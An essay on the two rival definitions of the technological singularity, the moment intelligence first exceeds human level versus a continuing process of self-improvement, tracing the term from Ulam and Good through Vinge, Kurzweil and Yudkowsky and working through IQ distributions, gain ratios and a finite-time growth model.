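# Defining the Singularity: a process of self-improvement or the moment intelligence first exceeds human level

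## Where the word comes from and how it came to have two meanings

The Singularity, also called the technological singularity, is a transition that greater-than-human intelligence would bring about. That intelligence might be a computer program, or a person whose brain or genes somebody has improved. Most writers on the subject expect the change to be very large, but they define the word differently. Some use it for the moment when a mind first exceeds the human level, and others for a continuing process in which intelligence improves intelligence. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site whose members have argued about it for years, lists several meanings, among them a time of very fast change and the creation of a mind that surpasses ours.

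Defining the Singularity as a moment or as a process affects whether and when we can say it has happened. A moment has a date, and later events can't undo it, but a process may stall or start so slowly that nobody can say when it began. Two people who agree on every detail of what a new machine can do may still disagree about whether the Singularity has come, because one defines it by the machine's level of intelligence and the other by what the machine does next. The two definitions exist partly because the word comes from a conversation about the pace of technology, while the idea of a mind that surpasses ours came from a separate source and was attached to the word.

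### Von Neumann's remark

After the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam mentioned a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know.

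Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. The borrowed term suggests a point where extrapolation fails, but neither it nor the rest of Ulam's sentence suggests a mind of any kind. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who later tied the word to superhuman minds, remarked in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

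The sentence is also weak evidence of what von Neumann thought. Ulam put quotation marks around the remark just before it, a worry that people might lose interest in abstract science, but not around this one, so the phrase may be Ulam's own. He was also writing from memory, after von Neumann's death. The sentence appears word for word in a draft that Ulam sent to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer at the end of December 1957, with the excuse that he had written it in haste (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) shortened the sentence in *The Singularity Is Near* and printed it as a quotation from von Neumann.

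An essay that von Neumann published himself, *Can we survive technology?* (1955), is a more reliable guide. He blamed the crisis of his time on rapid progress and its probable further acceleration, in a passage that the later post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces. He argued that the effects of technology had grown to the scale of the earth, so people could no longer absorb them by spreading into new territory. This argument fits Ulam's report well and does not involve greater intelligence.

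### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of machines that overtake people has a separate history. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, expected in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this line in a timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, developed in stages an explanation of how machines could do this.

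In a 1959 report, which Stafforini excerpts in a collection of quotations, Good imagined a machine "good enough" for people to use it to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. His threshold was the ability to design machines, and he did not compare it with human ability.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In this version, the machine has the potential of a human genius before it starts the design work. In a note, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than anything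 yet seen in any science, so the word still described the pace of research rather than the growth of a machine's intelligence.

The passage that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most of them date to 1965 and some to 1966. Good begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition sets a high level of ability, since the machine must beat even the ablest person by a wide margin in every intellectual activity. It doesn't matter how the machine came to exist or what it does afterwards, so a machine that met the standard and then sat idle would still be ultraintelligent.

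Good then argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses us in all such activities could design even better machines. He says there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. His premise establishes only that the machine can design better machines than people can. An explosion also requires each generation to be able to improve on itself, by amounts that do not dwindle to nothing. Good then returns to the first such machine and calls it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to control it.

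Good's text therefore supports both meanings. Those who take the Singularity to be a moment can cite the arrival of the first ultraintelligent machine, which Good treats as the turning point in human invention, while those who take it to be a process can answer that the machine matters because of the explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers opens *The Singularity* (2010) with Good's argument and distinguishes the "event" of machines becoming more intelligent than humans from the explosion that may follow it. He adds that people now often use "singularity" for the explosion.

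Good presented the level and the explosion together, but neither strictly needs the other. To start the loop, a machine has to be good at designing machines, but it need not outdo us at law or poetry, and Good's 1959 version did not require that. A machine might also reach the level and improve nothing. Good took that possibility from a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one, and in his 1962 essay he likewise supposed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself. His answer was that the machine could improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That may well save the explosion, but the explosion would still depend on a further step after the machine reaches the level, and that step might not happen.

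Good's 1962 essay also describes a route to explosive progress without intelligent machines. He wrote that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope for such progress would lie with "specially bred men and women", who might then break through the ceiling. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed.

### Kurzweil's period and Yudkowsky's three schools

The word had picked up more meanings by the time it reached a wide public. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. On the same page he calls it a "transforming event", and two pages later he writes that the early stages of the transition have already begun. He thus describes it as both a moment and a period, though his formal definition is the period.

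Acceleration drives Kurzweil's period. He holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and he concludes that the twenty-first century will produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure matches a simple sum in which the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, giving 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. The sum does not depend on whether any mind has passed the human level. Kurzweil does expect technology to match and then vastly exceed the best human traits, but he calls this the most important implication of the Singularity rather than defining the Singularity by it. He also does not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense. He writes that growth rates would stay finite and that history would only appear to break, at least to people who had not enhanced themselves.

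Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were combining several ideas under one name. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive.

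Yudkowsky calls Vinge's view the "event horizon." On this view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind. In its strong form, the view is that nobody can predict that future at all. To predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue does. Likewise, to predict anything a superhuman mind did, you would have to be as intelligent as that mind.

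Good and Yudkowsky both belong to the intelligence explosion school. It holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so if technology makes minds smarter than the smartest living humans, those minds can build technology that increases intelligence further. In Yudkowsky's example, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. The school's strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that intelligence rises to orders of magnitude beyond ours before it reaches physical limits.

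Yudkowsky mainly argues that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, under which no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress would no longer follow the old curve once the minds doing the research ran at the speed of transistors.

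Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word and so treats unpredictability as its original meaning, but Ulam had used "singularity" in print in 1958 to describe acceleration. Yudkowsky's scheme also doesn't settle whether the Singularity is a moment or a process. In the explosion school, self-improvement begins once technology creates minds smarter than any living human, so the moment comes first and the process follows, as in Good. His standard for definitions is more useful here. He holds that a definition without premises and consequences is not yet a thesis, and he rejects an older definition from the Extropians, a futurist movement, who had called the Singularity the time when technological development is at its fastest, because nothing follows from picking out that time.

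### The two definitions

Acceleration and unpredictability are thus two more meanings of the word, and both can occur without any new kind of mind. Technology sped up for centuries while humans did all the inventing, and a war can make the next decade impossible to forecast. Neither meaning is relevant to the dispute over whether the Singularity is a moment or a process, unless an argument depends on it. Someone might argue, for example, that the human level matters because forecasts fail beyond it.

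Good joined the two ideas that remain. The threshold definition treats the Singularity as the moment when an intelligence produced by technology first exceeds human level, while the process definition treats it as a continuing process in which each gain in intelligence helps produce the next.

"Human level" can mean the level of the average person, the ablest person or humanity working together, and when the Singularity occurs under the moment definition depends on which is chosen. Good used the ablest person in every activity as his standard. The process definition needs no such standard, but it does require what writers on the subject call recursive self-improvement, in which whatever has improved carries out the next round of improvement.

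Neither definition mentions computers. The LessWrong entry allows that people with augmented brains or altered genes could start an intelligence explosion, and Good had looked to specially bred geniuses in 1962, so both definitions can be tested on human beings. Suppose a researcher raises her own intelligence and then uses her improved mind to work on the next enhancement. Suppose instead that geneticists engineer a child for intelligence, and she grows up to be cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

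## The Singularity as the moment human level is exceeded

The threshold definition owes most to Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He said the change would come because technology was about to create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". Vinge saw four ways this could happen. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as superhuman entities. The interface between a computer and its user might become so intimate that we could reasonably consider the user superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find a way to improve the natural human intellect.

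Every route except the biological one depends on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady progress of hardware over the preceding decades. He expected the event within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making similar thirty-year predictions for about three decades, so he also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge treated faster progress as a consequence of exceeding human-level intelligence. He argued that progress will go much faster once a greater intelligence drives it, and he saw no reason why it should not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. But for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

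Vinge did not always define the Singularity as the moment human level is exceeded. Later in the same essay, he imagined a future where the Singularity does not arrive because hardware stops improving, and wrote that we would miss "the intellectual runaway that is the essence of the Singularity". He thus described its essence both as a level of mind and as a runaway. He probably felt no need to choose, since he expected the runaway to follow the superhuman mind within months or even days.

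Vinge's shorter statements lean towards defining the Singularity as the moment intelligence exceeds human level. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes two of them in its entry *Singularity*. In the magazine *Omni* in 1983, he wrote that history would reach "a kind of singularity" when we create intelligences greater than our own. In a 2001 interview with *Locus*, he said that for him the fundamental reason for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human.

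### The Singularity Institute's version

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adopted the threshold definition. Nova (2004) copied the Institute's introduction to the subject into a blog post titled *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*. The Institute wrote that within years or decades humanity would be able to surpass "the upper limit on intelligence" that had held since our species arose, perhaps by enhancing the brain, linking brains to computers or building AI. It called this event the Singularity and added that the effect "snowballs once it occurs", because the first smarter minds can create minds that are smarter still. On this account, the Singularity occurs before the snowballing begins.

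The Institute also used a shorter definition, "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blog post with the same definition, adds two routes to the list: genetic engineering and emulating a brain on a computer from a very detailed scan. Some of these technologies may arrive much earlier than others, but any of them would bring about the Singularity if it became sophisticated enough.

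Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles* that the Singularity is "simply the creation of greater-than-human intelligence", but he required it to be technological, meaning that the greater intelligence had to involve better hardware. A brilliant idea or a new personal philosophy did not qualify, because people had to bring the event about by, as he put it, pushing buttons. He wanted to exclude the many prophecies and rituals that promise some kind of higher mind. Although he did not mention it, the requirement also excludes the occasional birth of a child who will grow up to be the most able person alive, which would otherwise be a candidate for the Singularity.

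The definition later became less precise. The organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit, quoted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, described the Singularity as an "event horizon" in the predictability of technology that follows the creation of strong AI or the enhancement of human intelligence. They treated greater intelligence as the cause and the Singularity as the resulting limit on prediction. On his website, Yudkowsky complained that the term had a "much narrower meaning" when the Singularity Institute began and has since picked up unsavoury connotations. He advised readers to forget the word and focus on the possibility that technology may soon break the upper bound on intelligence.

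### Hanson's complaint

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson tried to define the idea more precisely, because he thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it long enough to test it. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular, and thirteen did. I. J. Good was invited but is not among the thirteen to whom Vinge replied. An open discussion followed for two weeks in September on the email list of the Extropians, a futurist movement.

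In his replies, Vinge reduced his view to two claims. The first is that creating superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that such intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this "a limited notion" and said explicitly that it did not require anything to become infinite. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, had used the name "Verticality" for an extremely steep rise in the pace of technology. Vinge answered that this was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence.

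The claim about understanding is milder than Vinge's 1983 expectation that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". Hanson (1998), in a post titled *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, accepted that Vinge no longer literally meant "unknowable" and found the new phrase hard to object to. Hal Finney, another member of the list, gave a reason to doubt the strong version of the claim. People often said that we would understand posthumans no better than insects understand us. Finney (1998) pointed out that a butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and so predicts the one fact about us that matters to it. People might likewise foresee some of what a far greater mind will do without following its thoughts.

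Vinge restated his two claims on the list and added that they left the form of the post-human world entirely open. After a week and a half, Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle." He wrote that he had assumed Vinge had a concept specific enough to analyse, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also held dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would come and how fast things would then change, but these were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

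That last criticism is a little harsh, since Vinge did give a reason for expecting fast change, though it was mostly an analogy with earlier speed-ups. The rest is fair if we want a theory, because an economist can't test "Big changes will come", and the two claims include no growth rate or mechanism. It has much less force against a definition, which only has to pick out an event. People can then argue about what the event would cause. Vinge kept his opinions about timing and speed out of the concept, so someone who rejects them all can still use his word.

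### What the definition has in its favour

The threshold definition gives the Singularity a date, so forecasts about it can fail. Vinge's forecast will have failed if nobody has created a superhuman mind by the end of 2030, though he said only that a later date would surprise him. A comparable test is hard to imagine for the claim that a long process of improvement is under way, because its supporters can always say that the process is still speeding up.

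Another member of the 1998 discussion, den Otter, preferred this definition because it makes the Singularity "a real event at a certain (fixed) point in time" (den Otter, 1998). In his message, *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, he took the emergence of superintelligence as the beginning of the Singularity, and he called this "a more useful definition" in the full text, which Legg (1998) quoted in a reply. The phrase "the beginning of" allows for a longer process afterwards, but he would date the Singularity from the emergence of superintelligence.

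The definition is also neutral about the route. An AI, an enhanced adult, an engineered child and an upload (a human mind run as a computer emulation of a brain) can each qualify if they are intelligent enough. This matters because the routes have different politics and timetables, and a definition that mentioned only computers would assume without argument that biology cannot get there first. Several popular versions make this mistake. The science-fiction dictionary's own definition of the Singularity singles out the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. Molloy's (2001) summary of Yudkowsky's definition, in a later thread on the Extropians' list, left out enhanced humans and mentioned only AI.

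The threshold definition also doesn't depend on how fast the transition happens. Vinge divided the future into cases in which the Singularity doesn't happen (or nobody can recognise it), cases with a hard takeoff and cases with a soft one. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and it is hard when it happens fast. Vinge wrote that if he had to bet, he would rate a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no Singularity at all because we never learn to manage the complexity of our software. In his replies to the thirteen, he also said that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. Under the threshold definition, that slow transition would still be a Singularity, whereas a definition that required explosive speed would exclude it, even if the same superhuman minds arrived over fifty years.

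Finally, this definition separates the arrival of a mind above human level from what it might cause. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. The claim that a Singularity leads to an explosion can be tested if "Singularity" means only the arrival of such a mind, but it is true by definition, and so uninformative, if the term already includes the explosion.

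The definition excludes some cases, and Vinge accepted those exclusions. He agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom, would not lead to a Singularity without superintelligence. It might make people immensely rich for a while, but Vinge thought their tools and design problems would become too complex for them, and progress would level off.

### Whose level

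Vinge's wording leaves open whether human level means the level of the average person, the ablest person or humanity working together. The definition cannot be applied to an actual case until someone chooses one.

The average person's intelligence is too low a threshold for defining the Singularity. If a food supplement raised a child's intelligence from just below the average to just above it, technology would have produced an intelligence that exceeds the average human. By this standard, the Singularity would have happened, even though roughly half of humanity is already above the average and one more such person would change nothing.

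Most of those who use the threshold definition seem to mean exceeding the most capable humans. The Institute wrote of an upper limit, Yudkowsky wrote of an upper bound, and Molloy reported Yudkowsky's standard as "smartest humans". This could mean exceeding the single most capable person or exceeding the best human at each activity, so that the new mind must calculate better than the best mathematician and also negotiate better than the best diplomat. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine uses the second, more demanding standard. No human has ever met that standard relative to other humans, because even the most capable person is worse than somebody else at most things.

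Humanity working together is a still higher standard. According to an archived 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil places the Singularity at the date when computer intelligence significantly exceeds the sum total of human brainpower, and he writes that advances before then "will not represent the Singularity". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, describe a chain of events that leads from human-level AI to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". The institute had begun by discussing the upper limit on intelligence, which is a limit on single minds, but it was now publishing work that compared AI with all of humanity.

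Two forecasters who agree on the facts could still date the Singularity decades apart if they choose different standards from among these. Suppose that one machine slightly outperforms the best living scientist, and that its makers can afford to run only a hundred copies. The Singularity has then come if the standard is the ablest person, but not if it is humanity as a whole, because millions of researchers together still do far more than a hundred machines can. If machines stay expensive, the second standard may not be met for decades.

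### Which abilities, by how much, and how many minds

Intelligence also consists of more than one ability. In 1993 Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence". He meant to encourage work on human-computer teams, but the remark raises a problem for his definition. If written tests measure the relevant abilities, and if the person and the workstation count together as one mind, the threshold had already been crossed when he wrote. Since Vinge obviously did not think so, he must have had in mind abilities that the tests of the day did not measure, or a closer union than a person sitting at a screen.

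Surpassing humans at one task is not enough to count as exceeding human level. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, the year before the 1998 discussion, yet the participants still spoke of the Singularity as a future event. LessWrong quotes a much stricter standard, Bostrom's 1997 definition of a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A mind that revolutionised physics but lacked social skills would not meet it. The Singularity definition leaves unclear whether the many cases between these two standards exceed human level. Present AI systems are among those cases because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

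It may be unclear which part of a mind to compare with a human's. Vinge came to think it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human's. It would be much like one of us "but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'", because its unconscious parts would be sorting vast amounts of information. Someone who talked to it might find its intellect ordinary even though its results were superhuman, which is a good reason to judge intelligence by results.

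"Exceeds" allows any margin above human level, however small, but many writers set a lower or higher threshold. In the *Locus* interview, Vinge recalled that his original thought, on a 1982 panel, was that things would be very different soon after we got a "human-equivalent" intelligence, which would make equality the turning point. A 2011 *New Yorker* article, which the science-fiction dictionary also quotes, describes the machine becoming "as strong as, if not stronger than" humankind. Bostrom's superintelligence is "much" smarter than we are, and Good's machine must "far surpass" us.

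The size of the margin matters because Vinge's concern applies only to a large one. He cared about the threshold because progress beyond it would become harder for us to understand, and he compared the gap to the one between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human being. A mind slightly more intelligent than the best living physicist would not baffle physicists, who already work with colleagues slightly more intelligent than themselves. So if "exceeds" has its ordinary meaning, the event can happen and leave the future about as easy to understand as before. If we require a gap as large as the one between chimpanzee and human, the event will deserve its name, but we can't date it precisely, since nobody knows how to tell when a gap has become that large. The computer scientist Toby Walsh has raised the more basic question of why the human level should be special at all.

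The natural reading of the threshold definition is that one mind is enough, because "first exceeds" refers to the first mind to exceed human level. Vinge wrote of "entities" and the Institute of "minds", but neither required a minimum number. Yudkowsky came closest to addressing the question in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He imagined a woman who wants to be the first upload, expects the first upload to win everything, and is content to leave the rest of humanity behind. By his definition she was not a Singularitarian, because Singularitarians work for a Singularity that the whole human race will share, and he told his readers that "it can't be a personal Singularity". But he conceded that the event she was trying to bring about "would qualify as the Singularity", even though it would involve only one mind.

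### An example with IQ

IQ scores can roughly quantify the difference between standards. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 160 is therefore (160 − 100) / 15 = 4 standard deviations above the average. If all 8 billion people alive had a score, and the scores followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, exactly, a fraction of about 0.0000317 would score above 160. That is 8 billion × 0.0000317, or about 253,000 people. The same calculation gives the following figures for other scores.

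| IQ score | Standard deviations above average | Share of people above it | Number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 4 billion |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 182 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 10.8 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 253,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.3 billion | 1 |

We estimate the most able person's score as the one that only one person in 8 billion exceeds. That score is about 6.33 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 100 + 6.33 × 15 = 195. The top score would vary by chance, falling between 192 and 202 in nine out of ten populations of this size.

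Suppose that a technology raises a woman's score from 130 to 160. She is now far above average, but she was already well above average before the enhancement. She is still about 35 points below the ablest person, and enough people to fill a city score higher than she does without any technology. She is therefore a case of the Singularity if "human level" means the average person, but nowhere near one if it means the ablest. A further treatment that raised her score to 200 would probably put her above everyone alive. It might not put her above everyone who has ever lived, because the same calculation for some 100 billion people also gives a highest score of about 200. The table can't be used to compare her with humanity working together, because there is no score for a group of 8 billion people.

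The IQ example is limited because IQ measures rank. A score of 160 means that about one person in 31,600 scores higher, not that the person has 1.6 times as much of anything as someone who scores 100. A mind that beats every human would rank first whether it were slightly better than the best human or a million times better. The scale therefore stops being useful at the point where the threshold definition needs it, when the margin above the best human begins to matter.

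The upper end of the scale is also mostly extrapolation. A test maker may calibrate a new test on some 3,000 people, and a group that size has about a one in ten chance of including anyone at 160. Nobody has checked that the bell curve holds at 195. Small errors in the curve have large effects at this end of the scale. If the true spread were 16.5 points instead of 15, about 1.1 million people would be above 160, more than four times as many. The tests are also designed for humans. A program that has read every published test could get a perfect score, and we would learn little about whether it could run a laboratory.

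### A standard that moves

Even if everyone agreed on the ablest person, a list of abilities and a margin, they would still have to choose which era's ablest person to use. Michael Lorrey raised this problem on the Extropians' list in September 1998, in a post titled *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (Lorrey 1998). He suggested that a singularity is only "the horizon of any man's vision of the future". As we approach it, our own intelligence grows and we can imagine further ahead, so the horizon recedes. He concluded that the Singularity "is ALWAYS in the future. It will NEVER be reached."

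Lorrey supported this by comparing groups of people today. Some, he wrote, must already find the civilisation of the internet superhumanly incomprehensible, so from their point of view its users have gone over the horizon. The users still think of themselves as ordinary and see the superhuman as an ideal for improvement that lies further ahead. He expected every later generation to think the same way, however far it had advanced.

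As it stands, the argument is about what people can foresee, and den Otter's answer rebuts that part. If the Singularity is the emergence of superintelligence, it happens on a particular day, whether or not people at the time feel they have crossed a horizon. He also thought the comparison with the internet was poor, because people with and without it differ in knowledge but belong to one species, while a superintelligence would be like "a completely alien life form".

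But Lorrey's point about who counts as human is harder to dismiss, and it does apply to the threshold definition. Suppose a clinic raises its patients' intelligence a little every year, and everyone still regards the patients as human, as they surely would. The ablest human is then always one of last year's patients, and each new patient exceeds that standard only by the small amount the clinic added this year. After fifty years the patients may be far more intelligent than anyone alive today, even though there was no year in which something nonhuman plainly surpassed human beings. IQ tests also use a moving standard. Test makers reset the average to 100 from time to time, so if everybody became ten points cleverer, the average on the next edition would still be 100.

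Setting the standard at a past date solves this problem. If "human level" means the ablest unenhanced person as of a stated year, the clinic's patients cannot change it, and one of them will be the first to exceed it. But the choice of year is arbitrary, and the moment will probably go unnoticed, since the first patient to exceed the standard will differ very little from the patient before her.

Vinge replied three days later and agreed with Lorrey that a person who becomes greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred the word "singularity", mainly because of the size of the change he expected. "Horizon" reminded him of past technological horizons, which the natural flexibility of the human mind had accommodated. He thought this change would very likely be of a different order, even if enhanced people adapted to it easily.

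His other reason was that when we speak of people moving towards a horizon, we assume that the same people arrive. Vinge doubted this for changes as large as the one from an embryo to a child, and for minds made up of many processes that start, stop and recombine, like the distributed computer systems that engineers were then designing. If some of those processes were as capable as a human being, he could not easily see such a mind as "us" moving along to better things. He did see one advantage in Lorrey's word "horizon", which implies that the change is ongoing.

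## The Singularity as a continuing process of self-improvement

Under the process definition, the Singularity requires gains in intelligence to be used to produce further gains. Suppose a clinic raises its patients' intelligence every year. If the patients go on to work there and their added intelligence helps them find the next year's treatment, the Singularity may be under way before any of them surpasses the most capable unenhanced person. It is not under way if they all become novelists and lawyers instead, however intelligent they get.

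The process definition has three conditions:

1. A round of work raises the intelligence of those who do the work, or produces a more intelligent successor.
2. The raised intelligence does the next round.
3. The rounds continue.

The definition includes successors because it may be easier for a machine to build a new machine than to alter itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says an AI improves itself when it rewrites its own code, writes an entirely new AI, builds a better chip factory or earns money to buy more time on servers. He rejects stricter definitions, including one under which an isolated program improves only if its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it) rises. It is easy to prove that self-improvement is extremely slow under that definition. But a machine could invent powerful technology without improving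 in that sense, so we can't use the proof to predict what machines will do.

Evolution does not meet the second condition. Natural selection made our ancestors more intelligent over millions of years, but they did not use that intelligence to direct further selection. Gains that nobody uses don't meet it either. A simple test is whether the next improvement would have been smaller or later without the last one. Damien Sullivan, a member of the 1998 discussion on the Extropians' list, described a case that passes, in which an engineer uses each chip to design a faster one. Sullivan doubted that anyone could build the chips of his day without their predecessors, or at least that anyone could do so within two years.

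### What "continue" requires

A process can go on forever and achieve almost nothing, so the third condition needs a measure of how much each round achieves. The gain ratio is the size of one round's improvement divided by the size of the previous round's. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale of intelligence. With a ratio of 0.5, later rounds add 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, and the total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 but never exceeds it. With a ratio of 1, every round adds 10 points, so the total grows without limit. With a ratio above 1, each round adds more than the last. The table shows the total gain in points.

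| Rounds completed | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.9 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 41 | 50 | 132 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 65 | 100 | 1,133 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 88 | 200 | 66,485 |
| Limit | 20 | 100 | none | none |

If "continue" means that the total has no upper limit, a constant ratio of 1 or more between each gain and the one before it is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the nth round adds 10/n points, the gains (10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on) keep shrinking and their ratio rises towards 1, but the total still grows without limit. It would take more than 12,000 rounds to reach 100 points, though, so a process can continue in this mathematical sense and still be too slow to be useful to anyone living through it.

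We can't tell from the gain ratio alone whether a process will pass the human level. Suppose that a machine starts at 40 points and gains 10 in its first round, and that the most capable human stands at 100. With a ratio of 0.5 the machine stalls just below 60, and with a ratio of 0.9 it stalls just below 140. The second process still meets the threshold definition, because it passes 100 before it stalls. With a ratio of 1.5, the machine passes the most capable human in its fourth round, which is otherwise no different from the third or the fifth.

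### The growth equation

Rounds of research overlap, so people who model self-improvement usually treat it as continuous. Write I for the level of intelligence and t for time. The standard equation is

dI/dt = c·I^p

The left side is the speed at which intelligence rises. The constant c sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets how much faster a more intelligent mind improves itself. If a mind that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, p equals 1. There are three regimes:

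- **p below 1:** intelligence grows without limit, but more slowly than an exponential. With p = 0 growth is linear, and with p = 1/2 it is quadratic.
- **p equal to 1:** growth is exponential, so intelligence doubles in equal periods.
- **p above 1:** intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time, T = 1 / [c·(p − 1)·I₀^(p−1)], where I₀ is the starting level.

With a starting level of 1, c = 0.1 per year and p = 2, the formula gives T = 10 years. Intelligence reaches 2 after 5 years, 10 after 9 years and 100 after 9.9 years. With p = 1 and the same c, intelligence reaches only about 2.5 after 9 years.

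If every round takes the same time, a gain ratio of 1 corresponds to p = 0, and a constant ratio above 1 corresponds to p = 1. When p exceeds 1, the ratio keeps rising. A constant ratio below 1 doesn't fit the equation for any value of p. The equation never produces a ceiling, so someone who expects self-improvement to level off has to add one.

The equation doesn't include human-level intelligence. The starting level could be that of a mouse or a Nobel laureate, and the curve has no kink where it passes human level. This is the clearest difference between the two definitions. A process could have a p above 1 even if humans had never existed, but people can't apply the threshold definition until they agree on whose intelligence sets the standard.

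The process definition still needs a scale of intelligence, and the choice of scale can determine whether growth appears to accelerate. If intelligence I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. IQ points don't solve this problem, because they measure a person's rank relative to others. Growth to infinity in finite time would appear on both scales, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

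### Weak and strong singularities

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) defines a "weak" singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a "strong" one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. A quantity that goes to infinity passes every level that anyone could propose as human, so a strong singularity would settle any dispute about whether a weak one had occurred. But a weak singularity doesn't imply a strong one, since Kendiukhov points out that growth before machines exceed us could be linear or even slower.

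In Kendiukhov's basic model, human engineers first double AI's level every 18 months. AI starts at 1 and humans are at 100, a ratio he bases on a rough comparison of supercomputers with the brain. AI catches up after about 10 years. It then does its own engineering, the exponent p changes from 1 to 2, and the level goes to infinity about 2.2 years later, roughly 12 years after the start. Kendiukhov offers these numbers only as an illustration. An error of a factor of ten in the human figure would move the date by just under five years.

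The model assumes that machines take over the engineering when they reach human-level intelligence, but the growth equation doesn't require that assumption. Kendiukhov allows that the faster growth could begin earlier, because a machine might be better than people at developing AI while still being less intelligent in general.

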